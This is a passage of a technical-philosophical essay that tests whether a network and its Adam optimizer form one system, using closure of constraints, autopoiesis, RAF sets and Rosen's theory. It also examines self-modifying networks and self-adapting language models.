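Momentum gave the one-weight network a single number to carry between steps. Adam, an optimizer that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, carries two for each weight. One is a running average of the gradient, m, and the other is a running average of the squared gradient, s:

m(t+1) = 0.9 m(t) + 0.1 g(t)

s(t+1) = 0.999 s(t) + 0.001 g(t)²

w(t+1) = w(t) − α m(t+1) / √s(t+1)

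The learning rate α sets the step size and usually defaults to 0.001. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, and adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Here m is an average of gradients, so its sign is opposite to that of the earlier momentum.

On the first step of the noise-free run, the gradient is −2. The corrected averages of the gradient and its square are −2 and 4, so the weight rises by 0.001 × 2/2 = 0.001. If the target were 200x instead of 2x, the gradient would be −200, but the weight would still rise by 0.001 because dividing by √s cancels the size of the gradient. The squared average therefore makes a large difference to how the weight changes, so it meets the first condition for being a constraint.

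### What depends on what

No one seems to have published an analysis of an optimizer in these terms, so the entries in this table are our own.

| Part | What it constrains | Time scale | What it depends on | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | the calculation of outputs and gradients | one forward and backward pass | both averages and all the parts below them | both averages |
| Average gradient, m | the direction and size of weight changes | about 10 steps | the weights and all the parts below the averages | the weights |
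| Average squared gradient, s | the size of weight changes | about 1,000 steps | the weights and all the parts below the averages | the weights |
| Update rule | how gradients change the averages and weights | a whole run | engineers | the weights and averages |
| Learning rate | the size of weight changes | a whole run, or until a schedule changes it | engineers | the weights, and through them the averages |
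| Loss function | the calculation of gradients | a whole run | engineers | the weights and averages |
| Data supply | which examples arrive | a whole run | the people who wrote and selected the data | the weights and averages |
| Hardware | every calculation | years | a factory, electricity and technicians | the weights and averages |

The weights and the two averages depend on each other. If we changed w from 0.5 to 1.5 in the middle of a run, the next gradient and both averages would be different, and the averages would then change the weight differently. But the update rule, the loss function and the chip would stay the same, and so would the supply of examples in ordinary training on fixed data.

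The update rule is therefore like the constraint that helps to maintain the three but doesn't depend on them. If the weights and averages form a closed set, the optimizer's state is inside the boundary with the network, and its update rule is outside. This is close to candidate B, which contains the weights, gradient and optimizer state, though the gradient is better described as part of a process because the program replaces it at every step.

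### Do the averages last long enough?

At the usual setting, the squared average s changes slowly enough that treating it as constant during one update seems fair. Each step reduces a past gradient's share of s by 0.1%, so about 37% of that share is left after 1,000 steps. If the gradients are normally distributed noise around zero, s typically changes by about 0.14% in one update. Montévil and Mossio allow approximations like this, and point out that chemists treat protons as permanent without worrying about the very long run.

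The average gradient, m, is harder to classify. If the gradients are pure noise, m typically changes in one update by about 45% of its usual size, which is too much to count as staying the same while the weight changes. But if the gradients keep pointing the same way, m changes little and could count as a constraint. So m might qualify early in a run, while the weight is moving steadily toward its best value, and stop qualifying once noise dominates.

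These results also depend on the optimizer's settings. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with a decay rate of 0.95 instead of 0.999, which gives the squared average, s, a memory of about 20 steps and a typical change of about 7% per update. The definition of a constraint gives no threshold for how much change is too much. An engineer could presumably lower the decay rate until s no longer counted as a constraint, and so move the system's boundary without intending to.

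The weights qualify as constraints on the time scale of a single pass, because the program uses the same weights to compute the output and the gradient and changes them only afterwards.

Montévil and Mossio also argue that in a closed set, some fast-acting constraints must depend on slower ones, and some slow-acting constraints on faster ones. Their example of a slow constraint that depends on faster ones is alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that helps bone to mineralize. Cells make the enzyme faster than it acts. The weights and s have both kinds of dependence. A weight acts within a single pass, but its value comes from updates that s has shaped over a much longer period. The influence of s on training extends over hundreds of updates, but s is built from gradients that each take one pass.

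A slow constraint can depend on a fast process only if that process is reasonably stable, and early in training it isn't. Starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.001, the one-weight network's weight reaches about 0.88 after 1,000 noise-free steps. By then the squared gradient has fallen from 4 to about 1.25, but the corrected average is still about 2.2 because it includes gradients from earlier values of the weight. The two would fit the definition better late in a run, when the weight only fluctuates around its best value.

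### Three problems with the closed set

Even late in a run, the weights and averages may not meet the full definition, because it requires direct dependence. The weight depends directly on s, which appears in the line of the program that changes the weight. But the weight acts on the calculation of the gradient, and the program must then square and average the gradient to produce a new s. The update rule governs this squaring and averaging. Because s depends directly on the update rule, which is outside the set, and only indirectly on the weight, the set isn't closed.

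We could avoid this by treating everything from the example to the new average as one process. Montévil and Mossio allow this kind of grouping when the details don't matter. But then the answer depends on how finely we divide the program. We had the same problem with Markov blankets, where giving the output its own node in the graph changed the blanket.

The rule against splitting causes another problem. Suppose Adam trains the earlier two-layer network, with weights v and w. The gradient for v contains both weights, so Adam's running average of that gradient's square depends on v as well as on w. If we group the processes as before, v and its average form a closed set by themselves, and so do w and its average. The definition forbids this split, yet a network with 175 billion weights could split in the same way into 175 billion systems.

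I don't think Montévil and Mossio would accept that result. They introduced the rule to exclude independent systems, and v and w are not independent. They also expect living things to contain closed subsystems, and say that only the largest closed set should count. Reading the rule this way would put the weights back in one system, but it relies on the rule's purpose instead of its wording.

The most serious problem is that almost anything in a computer can stay the same while a process uses it. In a cell, the difference between materials and constraints is physical, because burning sugar destroys the sugar, while an enzyme survives the reaction it speeds up. But a program can read a number without changing it. Even the input x, the nearest thing the network has to a raw material, survives the forward pass. In software, the difference between a constraint and a material mostly comes down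 to how soon the program overwrites a number, which is a weaker distinction than the one the theory was built on.

If the system included the developers, the hardware and the update rule would depend on the weights, but only indirectly. A company can sell access to a trained model and spend the money on chips and engineers. Montévil and Mossio consider a similar case, a group in which some people hunt and others cook. The members depend on one another, but the dependence on hunting is presumably indirect, because cooking comes afterwards, so the group wouldn't be strictly closed. The company's dependence on the weights is even less direct, since the money passes through customers, managers and suppliers before anyone writes a new update rule.

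### Is the optimizer a regulator?

Someone who considers the network and optimizer one system could argue that the optimizer doesn't need to take part in the basic loop, because it regulates the loop. Organisms have parts like this. In swimming bacteria, the signalling protein CheY links the receptors to the flagella. When CheY binds to the flagella, the bacterium stops swimming forward and tumbles, which changes its direction.

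In *Biological regulation* (2015), Bich, Mossio and colleagues use this example to distinguish regulation from ordinary feedback. The bacterium's metabolism makes the receptors and CheY and supplies their energy. But the signal that makes the bacterium tumble comes from changes in the receptors, not from changes in how much CheY the metabolism makes. The regulator therefore depends on metabolism to exist but works independently of it from moment to moment.

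This suggests that a regulator counts as part of a system only if the system produces it and it can vary independently of what it regulates. The optimizer as a whole meets only the second condition. A schedule can halve the learning rate regardless of the weights, and an engineer can replace the update rule mid-run. But neither the weights nor the gradients produce the schedule or the rule.

The running averages have the opposite problem. The loop of weights and gradients does produce them, but they can't vary independently, because the sequence of gradients determines them exactly. If all the gradients became ten times larger, s would gradually grow until the steps were back to their old size. Bich and colleagues would probably call this dynamic stability, in which the parts of a network compensate for a disturbance by adjusting to one another. They distinguish it from regulation, in which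 a separate mechanism controls the response.

Gradient clipping, which many engineers use alongside Adam, is the closest thing to a receptor in ordinary training. The program shrinks any gradient larger than a set threshold. Like the receptors, this mechanism responds to a particular condition and is separate from what it controls. But people wrote it and chose the threshold, and the network plays no part in maintaining it.

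An inherited design would not rule out organizational closure if the network had to maintain the optimizer. A bacterium inherits the genes for its receptors, but it has to keep making receptors from those genes. If its metabolism stopped, it would eventually have none.

### Reactions and catalysts

Another test comes from research on the origin of life. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed that a mixture of chemicals could sustain itself if its members catalysed one another's production. Wim Hordijk and Mike Steel developed a mathematical version of this idea, the RAF ("reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated") set. *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness* (Vieira and Gabora, 2026) applies RAF sets to AI.

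The test starts with a food set, the materials available from outside. A group of reactions is a RAF set if

1. every reaction has at least one catalyst that is in the food set or that the group produces, and
2. the group can make everything its reactions need, starting from the food set.

Vieira and Gabora don't say whether the optimizer belongs in the food set. To test it, we can write one step of training as three reactions:

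| What goes in | What comes out | Catalyst |
|---|---|---|
| weight and example | gradient | loss function |
| gradient and old averages | new averages | update rule |
| old weight and new averages | new weight | update rule |

We put the examples, the loss function and the starting values of the weight and averages in the food set. If we also include the update rule, all three reactions have a catalyst and all their ingredients are available, so training passes the test. If we leave the rule out, no reaction produces it, so the second and third reactions have no catalyst. The first still works by itself, so the network computes a gradient but never uses it to update the weight.

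Training therefore passes or fails depending on where we put the update rule, which is what we wanted the test to tell us. Passing also means little, because even a single reaction passes if its ingredients and catalyst all come from outside. Baking bread is a RAF set if we supply the flour, water and oven. A useful version for our question would require the group to produce its own catalysts. The weights might partly pass, since each weight in the two-layer network helps produce the other's gradient without being consumed, but the update rule would still fail because the group doesn't produce it.

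(The definition also treats catalysts as alternatives, so that one is enough. An update needs both a rule and a chip to run it on, so the table has to count the two together as one catalyst. Otherwise the test would let a chip update the weights without any instructions.)

Vieira and Gabora focus more on the representations inside a network than on how it is trained. They treat attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different words, as a reaction. The catalyst is a "query", which the model computes from one word, because it determines how much information to take from each of the others. Their food set for a machine includes the prompt and the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers the model learned in training to represent each word. This makes sense in deployment, when the embeddings are fixed. During training, the optimizer is still changing them,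 so by Vieira and Gabora's own distinction the embeddings would be products rather than food.

Vieira and Gabora conclude that current AI has only limited, task-bound organization of this kind, without persistent closure. A language model can often do a new task without any change to its weights if the prompt includes a few worked examples. Vieira and Gabora suggest that the prompt triggers a temporary RAF set, which dissolves when the prompt changes. They also describe language models as having "static" closure, fixed by their training. This is compatible with their conclusion that persistent closure is missing if "persistent" means that the closure keeps reorganizing itself, as a person's ideas do when the person encounters something that contradicts them.

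There is little evidence for any of this, and they describe their experiments as illustrations. In one, they simulated 50 possible reactions among 20 elements, with 3 elements as food, and varied the chance that a given element would catalyse a given reaction. Below about 12%, the largest RAF set had fewer than five reactions. Above about 15%, it grew quickly to include most of the 50. This is a known property of random reaction networks, and it doesn't show that a trained neural network is such a network.

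Vieira and Gabora trained a two-layer model to fill in missing tokens and found that its attention became concentrated on fewer tokens as training went on. They interpret this as the formation of a reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated (RAF) set, but they didn't search the model for one. Attention could also become more concentrated because the model had learned which tokens were useful, and that would happen with or without mutual catalysis. They propose adapting existing algorithms for finding RAF sets to real networks, which would be a much better test.

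### Rosen and the question of what makes the maker

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had an earlier way of asking whether the update rule has to come from inside the system. He borrowed Aristotle's distinction between a material cause, which is what something is made from, and an efficient cause, which is what makes it. If f turns A into B, then A is the material cause of B and f is the efficient cause. According to Rosen, a material system is an organism if and only if it is "closed to efficient causation", meaning that the system itself produces every efficient cause within it.

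In the forward pass of the one-weight network, the input x is the material, and the weight turns it into the output wx. The optimizer makes the new weight, using the old weight and the gradient as material. But the optimizer's update rule comes from an engineer, and nothing in the system makes it, so the system isn't closed. In a cell, tracing what makes each component eventually leads back to the cell's own products.

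Montévil and Mossio based their definition partly on Rosen's, but found his too abstract because it is hard to tell which things in an organism are the efficient causes. This is less of a problem for training, since the program specifies what acts on what. Rosen's test also avoids most of the trouble with time scales and direct dependence. We only need to ask what produces each efficient cause, and the update rule fails because nothing in the system produces it.

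*Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) also treats closure as a circular organization of efficient causes, and warns against confusing it with feedback loops or recursive algorithms. Training is both a feedback loop and a recursive algorithm. The paper also argues that no algorithm can fully capture how an organism produces the conditions of its own existence, although a computer can simulate parts of it. If this is right, training fails the closure test because it is an algorithm. Even if the argument is wrong, training fails because it doesn't produce its own update rule, as the table of dependences shows.

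Some of Rosen's followers criticize AI on different grounds. In *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, Soto-Astorga and Letelier classify current AI systems, including language models, as "reactive", meaning that their next state follows from their present state and some fixed parameters. The one-weight network and its optimizer fit this description well if we add the next training example to what determines the next state. Rosen contrasted reactive systems with anticipatory ones, which act on predictions from an internal model. But Soto-Astorga and Letelier note that he never really connected his work on anticipation to his work on organization. Calling a system reactive describes how it behaves over time, and we can't use that to decide whether the optimizer is part of the same system as the network.

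### From closure to agency

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) uses closure to argue that AI systems are not agents. An organism's most basic goal is to stay alive, because its parts have to keep producing one another. An algorithm gets its instructions, objective and computing environment from people. Jaeger describes current AI as "too flat" for closure and doesn't think more data or larger models will help.

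He seems right about size, because adding weights to a network adds parts that depend on the update rule without making the update rule depend on any of them. His claim that an algorithm's instructions stay fixed needs qualifying. Training changes the weights, which largely determine what the network does with its input. In that sense, training rewrites many of the network's instructions, while the procedure that rewrites them stays fixed.

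Jaeger also concedes that some programs can capture the circular structure of closure if their operations can redefine the program's own rules. So current AI lacks closure because of how people build it, and a network that produced its own update rule would weaken this part of his case. It wouldn't change his conclusion, because he has a separate argument about hardware. A cell makes the enzymes that read its genes by reading those genes, whereas software doesn't build the computer it runs on. He doubts that even a perfectly closed simulation would be alive.

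That second argument is more about agency and life than about boundaries. Even if it is correct, it doesn't settle whether the weights and running averages form one system inside the computer.

### Is closure too easy to achieve?

In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) consider it "highly unlikely" that anything outside biology achieves closure. If a network's weights and Adam's running averages of squared gradients count as a closed set, Mossio and Bich are wrong, and people create a new closed system every time they start a training run with Adam. It is more plausible that the definition is flawed or that we misapplied it.

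The philosopher Justin Garson has raised a similar objection against theories that explain biological functions by self-maintenance. Suppose gas leaks into a laboratory and knocks out any scientist who tries to seal the leak. The leak helps keep itself going, but it would be absurd to say that its function is to knock out scientists. Garson's other example is panic disorder, in which each attack makes a person more anxious and so more likely to have another.

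Closure theorists can exclude the gas leak fairly easily, since it isn't a set of constraints that produce one another. For the same reason, Mossio and Alvaro Moreno deny closure to billiard balls that bounce around a frictionless table forever. The motion keeps itself going, but it doesn't make or repair the balls. Panic disorder is a little harder to exclude. Closure theorists can reply that its parts belong to a larger closed system, the person, and that only the largest closed set counts.

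Neither answer clearly rules out the weights and squared averages. They help determine each other's values, and no larger closed system contains them unless we count the developers. Whether the billiard-ball answer rules them out depends on the earlier dispute over whether an update produces a weight or only changes what a memory cell holds.

Defenders of the theory can also treat closure as a simplification for building models, rather than a definition that has to sort every case correctly. We judge a model by whether it helps scientists explain things and design experiments, so an odd counterexample about a gas leak does little damage to it. Montévil, the cancer researcher Ana Soto and their colleagues have used constraints in this way to model how breast cells form tissue in a gel. The experimenters can change the constraints on the cells and see what each one contributes.

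Judged in this way, closure is modestly useful for training. It draws attention to the weights' dependence on the running averages, which is a reason to check what happens when an engineer resumes a run with the saved weights but fresh averages. Suppose the gradients are mostly noise. In an established run, m is typically about 0.23 times √s in size, so each weight moves by about 0.23 times the learning rate. After a restart, both corrected averages contain only the first gradient, so their ratio is 1 or −1, and every weight moves by the full learning rate. The first step is therefore more than four times the usual size. An engineer could work this out without having heard of closure, but the table of dependences makes the problem easier to notice.

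This defence doesn't settle where the system ends. A model of training that includes the averages is useful for studying restarts, and one that leaves them out is useful for studying a deployed network. If usefulness is the standard, we can keep both models, and we have no grounds for treating one model's boundary as more real than the other's. But Montévil and Mossio present closure as, in principle, a clear-cut way to separate an organism from its environment.

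## Networks that carry out more of their own updating

Ordinary training fails the closure test mainly because engineers write the update rule and nothing in the network maintains it. If that is right, a network that takes over part of the optimizer's work should get a different result on at least some of the tests. Researchers have built several such networks but mostly didn't ask where the system ends, so the test results below are our own unless we name a source.

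### Weights that respond to nearby signals

Predictive coding, a method that grew out of theories of the brain, replaces the separate backward pass with the network's own activity. Each layer's activity is used to predict the next layer's, and the activities shift until the total prediction error is as small as possible. Each weight then changes by the product of a step size, the error at one end of its connection, and the activity at the other end.

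In a network with output vwx, the input x is multiplied first by v and then by w. If x = 1, v = 1 and w = 2, a forward pass gives a middle value of 1 and an output of 2. With a target of y = 4, predictive coding holds the output at 4 and lets the middle value h change. The two errors are h − 1 and 4 − 2h, and the sum of their squares is smallest at h = 1.8, where the errors are 0.8 and 0.4. Predictive coding then raises v by 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 times the step size and w by 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72 times the step size. Backpropagation would raise them by 4 and 2 times the step size. Both methods raise both weights, but in predictive coding the formula for changing v doesn't contain w, which affects that change only through h.

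The activations now calculate the error, which the optimizer did before. The multiplication rule, the step size, the timing and the target still come from outside the network. Moving the error calculation changes the result of the leak test. In ordinary training, information reached the weights without passing through the network's input. Here, the weights and settled activations determine the next weights (if there is no momentum), and the target acts on the last layer like a second input. The network alone, candidate A, therefore has as good a boundary during training as candidate B had in ordinary training.

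The graph test doesn't detect the difference. If we give every intermediate number in backpropagation its own node, w isn't in v's Markov blanket there either, because the program passes the error back one layer at a time. The autopoiesis and closure results don't change, since engineers still write the rule.

### Software that can't leave its hardware

If a weight's change depends only on signals at its two ends, the physics of the connection could make the change without a program. In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) argue for building machines of roughly this kind. In a mortal computer, the calculations are inseparable from the hardware, so the machine loses what it has learned when the hardware fails. Ordinary software is "immortal" because engineers can copy it to another machine. Giving up this copying saves energy. Ororbia and Friston say that moving data between a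 processor and separate memory chips takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic on those data.

By their definition, a computer is mortal if and only if

1. a Markov blanket and an internal model that relates it to its surroundings specify its physical form;
2. it has characteristic states that it must keep to in order to persist, and these lead it to seek resources;
3. it regulates those states, much as a body regulates its temperature;
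4. its fast activity, its slower learning and its still slower changes of structure all reduce free energy;
5. its hardware and software are designed together, so that the hardware can physically carry out all of this.

An ordinary deep network fails the first condition. Ororbia and Friston call it "amorphic" because we can write its equations without referring to any physical machine.

The best argument for treating the network alone as the system is that engineers can copy its weights without the optimizer. That argument doesn't apply to mortal computation. But the definition of mortal computation doesn't help us find a boundary, because it already specifies the blanket. Ororbia and Friston also equate operational closure with the independence of inside and outside given the blanket. These are different properties, since variables can share a blanket without maintaining each other.

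Mortality is also different from precariousness. One of Ororbia and Friston's examples is the homeostat, an electromechanical device built by the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. Whenever a variable left its permitted range, the homeostat tried other switch settings until the variable returned. It would lose its settings if someone destroyed it, but it didn't have to keep rebuilding its switches.

Another of their examples is much more like a cell. Researchers put platinum electrodes in an acidic metal solution, and the current made iron threads grow between them. The threads conducted better than the solution did, so each one helped to channel the current that maintained it. A thread that carried no current dissolved, whereas a weight under weight decay does not decay once the updates that maintain it stop. The threads still depended on an outside power supply, as a bacterium depends on sugar from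 its surroundings.

### Learning derived from free energy

Spisak and Friston (2025), in *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle*, claim to derive a network's learning rule instead of imposing one. If learning followed simply from a network having a boundary, there would be a strong case for placing the optimizer inside that boundary.

The activity of an attractor network settles into stable patterns, which can serve as memories. Spisak and Friston start with a system that has a Markov blanket and divide its interior into smaller units with blankets of their own. Each unit has a state σ between −1 and 1, and a weight J scales the signal from one unit to another. A weight is therefore part of the boundary between two units but lies inside the network as a whole. With a few more assumptions, the units' joint probabilities take the same form as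 in a Hopfield network, a standard attractor network. If each unit minimizes its own free energy, its average state is L(u), where u is its bias plus its weighted input and L is the S-shaped function L(u) = coth u − 1/u.

Up to this point, the weights are constants. Learning enters when Spisak and Friston let the units reduce free energy by a second, slower process, which changes the weights. For the weight from unit j to unit i, this gives

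ΔJᵢⱼ ∝ (σᵢ − L(uᵢ)) σⱼ

As in predictive coding, the weight change is proportional to the error at the receiving end times the activity at the sending end. Suppose there is no bias, the weight is 0.5, the sender's state is 0.6 and the receiver's is 0.8. Then u = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and L(u) is about 0.10, so the error is about 0.8 − 0.10 = 0.70. The weight rises by about 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.42 times the learning rate.

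Spisak and Friston derive the form of the rule, but they assume that the weights can change and do so in a way that reduces free energy. A network with frozen weights satisfies all the earlier steps of the derivation. The derivation is also unclear about which unit does the learning. According to the text, a unit changes how it acts on others, but the equations change the weight on its incoming signal, which determines how another unit acts on it. In the simulations, a program applies the rule, rather than either unit doing so by itself, and the researchers set the learning rate and a parameter that controls how random the activity is.

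The simulations do show a kind of self-maintenance. Spisak and Friston trained a network on ten images of handwritten digits, then ran it for 50,000 steps without input while the rule kept changing the weights. Afterwards it reconstructed noisy digits about as well as before, although some stored patterns had changed. They attribute this to the activity wandering back to the stored patterns and strengthening them. The weights shaped the activity that maintained them, without any data, which doesn't happen in ordinary training. But, as with weight decay, switching off the rule would have preserved the weights perfectly.

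### Neurons that avoid stimulation

Living neurons can change their connections without a program. In *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020), Masumori, Sinapayen and colleagues grew cultures of 47 to 110 neurons from rat embryo brains on a chip with 11,011 electrodes and connected the cultures to robots.

In the first experiment, a simulated robot moved along a line. Near a wall, the chip stimulated a few input neurons. If more than 5 of 10 chosen output neurons then fired within a set time, the robot turned round and the stimulation stopped. Over ten cycles, the time taken to turn fell quickly and stayed low. It didn't improve in this way when the stimulation stopped at random instead. Between the first and last five minutes, the other neurons' response to the stimulation fell, while the input neurons' response didn't change significantly. Masumori and colleagues infer that the connections from the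 input neurons had weakened.

The second experiment was harder and used a real two-wheeled robot in a square arena. A run succeeded if the reaction time fell by at least 30%, and only 2 of 5 runs did. In the other 3, the response to stimulation fell again.

The statistics are weaker than they look. Masumori and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the fall in response, and report p-values of 0.012 from six experiments and 0.023 from three. The smallest p-value an exact one-sided test of this kind can give is 1/64 (about 0.016) with six experiments and 1/8 with three. The calculation may have used something other than whole experiments as data points, but three failures are too few to establish much.

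They then simulated 100 neurons with a rule that depends on the timing of spikes. A connection strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if the order is reversed. When the two effects were equally strong, the connections from the input neurons grew whether or not the network could control the stimulation. When the weakening was 10% stronger and acted over a slightly longer time, those connections grew if the stimulation was controllable and shrank if it wasn't, as in the cultures. When the weakening was 40% stronger and acted over an even longer time, nearly all the connections shrank almost to zero and the network couldn't learn.

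Masumori and colleagues interpret this as a network regulating the boundary between self and non-self. An input that the network learns to control becomes part of the self, and the network cuts itself off from an input it can't control. The boundary can therefore exclude some of the cultured neurons in the dish, and it can also extend through the robot into the room. This defines control more than it defines a system's boundary. By the same standard, a lamp would be part of a person who had learned to use its switch, but a heartbeat they couldn't control would not.

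The cultures and the simulation are the most useful pair to compare for the optimizer question because they behave alike. Neither has a target or loss, and in both, the network's output affects its next input. But the cultured cells make the molecules that change their connections, and they would die if their metabolism stopped. In the simulation, a program supplies the spike-timing rule, and nothing the simulated neurons do keeps it running. By the standards of autopoiesis and closure, a living neuron therefore contains its own "optimizer" and a simulated one doesn't. Both tests depend on what produces the learning process, so they distinguish the two systems even though the learning looks the same.

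### A matrix that rewrites itself

In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a network that could use numbered addresses to look up and change any of its own weights. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022), which Schmidhuber co-authored, presents a more practical version.

For each input, their weight matrix W produces an output, a key, a query and a learning rate. The program applies W again to the key and to the query, and then changes W so that the key will retrieve something closer to what the query retrieved:

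new W = W + rate × (value for query − value for key) ⊗ key

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the first list by every number in the second. Suppose the key picks out a single column of W and retrieves 1, while the query retrieves 3. With a rate of 0.5, the key will retrieve 2 next time.

In ordinary training, the target and the learning rate come from outside the network, whereas here W generates both. Engineers still write the formula, and ordinary gradient descent sets the starting values of W in an earlier training phase. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which uses the same kind of matrix, describes those starting values as encoding the "seed" of the self-modification algorithm.

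Irie and colleagues compared their network with a DeltaNet, in which one fixed set of weights changes another. When the images to classify switched from handwritten characters to photographs, the self-modifying network got 53.3% of the photographs right and the DeltaNet 50.4%. On unseen levels of six video games, the self-modifying network had a normalized score of 20.0 and the DeltaNet 18.6, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. Without self-modification, the same network scored 15.3. Resetting the changes to W at fixed intervals lowered the self-modifying network's score to 16.1, so most of the gain from self-modification depended on letting the changes accumulate.

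W has four blocks of rows, which produce the output, key, query and learning rate. If we treat each update as a single process, as we did for Adam, the key, query and learning-rate blocks all help to change one another. They also help to change the output block, but in a single layer with fixed data, none of them depends on it. By Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure, the closed set therefore contains the three blocks that do the updating but, oddly, excludes the one that produces the output. With several layers, a lower layer's output feeds the updating blocks above it, and in a game, the network's actions also affect its later inputs. So the boundary depends on the number of layers and the task.

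The result is odd, but the test has been applied correctly. Closure depends on which parts maintain which others, and a part can do the useful work without maintaining anything.

Irie and colleagues point out that when one network programs another, the programmer's own weights stay fixed, and adding a third network to program it only moves the problem up a level. They avoid this regress for the weights by using one matrix for every level, but the formula for updating that matrix remains outside the closed set.

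### The optimizer as a second learner

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, keep a network and its optimizer on separate levels but argue that they are the same kind of thing, because both compress what they receive into stored numbers. The network compresses its training data, and the optimizer compresses the network's gradients.

We can check this for the one-weight network. Give the momentum a loss of its own, ½(m + g)², which is smallest when m = −g. One step of gradient descent on this loss, with a step size of 0.1, gives

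m − 0.1(m + g) = 0.9m − 0.1g

This is exactly the momentum's update rule. The momentum learns from gradients the way the weight learns from examples, but with a different loss.

This weakens any argument that w and m belong to different systems because one is a learner and the other is a tool, and it supports candidate B, which contains both. Behrouz and colleagues go further and describe the architecture together with its training process as a "joint system". But two learners can be of the same kind and learn from each other without being one system, as two chess players do when they improve by playing each other. The momentum's learning step also needs a formula and a step size, which neither the network nor the momentum produces.

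Behrouz and colleagues also present Hope, a model that learns its own update algorithm and has memory whose parts update at different rates. They describe a standard language model as having only two rates after training, because its attention adapts to every new piece of text and its other main layers never change. They report promising results for Hope on language modelling, continual learning and long texts. In Hope, choices that engineers would otherwise make move into the network. However, gradient descent or something like it still drives the learning, so a smaller fixed part remains.

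### A model that writes its own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the data that its optimizer trains it on. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", typically a list of statements that follow from the passage. A program fine-tunes the model on these statements, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. In an outer loop, the program trains the model to write more edits like those that improved its answers. Accuracy on the questions rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's own data worked better than data from GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model.

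In a second experiment, a small model solved visual puzzles from a few examples. In each self-edit, the model selected ways to vary the examples from a menu and set the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and which parts of the text counted toward the loss. After the model had learned to write self-edits, 72.5% of them led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before and 0% with no change to the weights. A configuration designed by people did better. The test covered only eight puzzles, with five edits for each, so 72.5% is 29 edits out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right configuration.

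The model now chooses the data and learning rate, but the fine-tuning procedure, the menu, the puzzles and the reward are still outside it. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, defines a self-edit in principle as any executable update procedure, which could include arbitrary code. In practice, it too restricts the model to writing data and settings, and a fixed operator changes the weights.

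The closure test should detect this difference, and it does. The learning rate depended only on engineers in the case of Adam, but in the puzzle experiment the model chooses it, so it depends on the model's weights. It also stays fixed while it shapes the fine-tuning, so it qualifies as a constraint. It resembles a biological regulator more closely than gradient clipping does, because the system produces it and can vary it separately from the gradients.

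The dependence is not quite circular, though. During the outer training, the program tests each fine-tuned copy, then returns to the earlier weights and trains them on the successful edits. The learning rate therefore affects the next version of the model only by affecting whether the edit succeeds. If the model kept its edited weights and used them to write the next edit, the dependence would be more direct. The leak test would also have to include the learning rate as a variable, since it would no longer be constant.

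### Models that help to build their successors

Zweiger and colleagues mention a variant in which one model, the teacher, writes the edits and another, the student, learns from them. The teacher would be rewarded for how much the student improves. A neural network would then do part of the updating, but it would not be the network whose weights change.

A language model that writes training code for its successor is in a similar position. It may even write the update rule, which stayed outside the network in all the artificial examples above. This route is more direct than the slow loop through training text because the model's output becomes part of the optimizer. It would be enough for closure if closure only required some model to produce the rule.

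But the dependence runs in one direction. Suppose model 1 writes the update rule that trains model 2, which writes the rule that trains model 3. Model 3 depends on model 2, and model 2 depends on model 1. Model 1 stays in its file, and neither later model helps maintain it. Candidate A fails for each model, and adding the optimizer doesn't help, because the rule that trains a model depends on a different model's weights.

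A defender of closure could object that this is too strict, because cells also work through successive copies. A ribosome usually doesn't build the same enzyme molecules that helped to build it. The mutual dependence that persists is between enzymes and ribosomes as kinds. A line of models and its training code could depend on each other in the same way.

That is a reasonable reply, but it moves the argument to successive models and to candidate D, which contains the developers. It would also count systems such as compilers as self-maintaining, which few people would accept. Programmers often use one version of a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for a chip) to build the next, so compilers as a kind depend on compilers. But programmers decide when to build a new version, fix it when it fails and could write a new one by other means.

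The same questions apply to models. To answer them, we could check whether the developers could still build a model's successor without that model, and whether the models could build it without the developers. This would be a better test than counting the lines of training code a model wrote, because the engineers might have written equivalent lines themselves, only more slowly. If only the developers can do it alone, the models are helping a system that was already closed without them. If neither can, they depend on each other, but the closed system includes the people, and it still doesn't follow that any single network forms one system with the optimizer that trained it.

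## What to conclude when the tests disagree

The table below lists the results for the network alone (A), the network with its gradients and optimizer state (B), and B plus the update rule, loss function, data supply and hardware (C). The same-time and whole-history results come from the network that follows a moving target, and the closure results are for a network trained with Adam.

| Candidate | Graph blanket | Same-time blanket | Whole-history blanket | Autopoiesis | Closure of constraints |
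|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail | Depends on the blanket chosen | Fail | Fail |
| B | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Depends on how finely we divide the program |
| C | Pass | Depends on whether the target is inside C | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A passes the whole-history test with the momentum as its blanket, but if the weight has its own random noise, the blanket must also include the output. C's passes mean little, because the parts it adds to B either never vary, like the update rule, or belong to the data. If the target is inside C, almost nothing outside C varies, so there is little for C to be independent of. If the target is outside, C has the same variables as B and gets the same results.

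Counting passes would be a mistake, because any set of variables passes the first test. In ordinary training, where the weights have no noise of their own, B does better than A only on closure, and only if we treat several lines of the program as one process. C does no better than B on any nontrivial test.

### Why a system can pass one test and fail another

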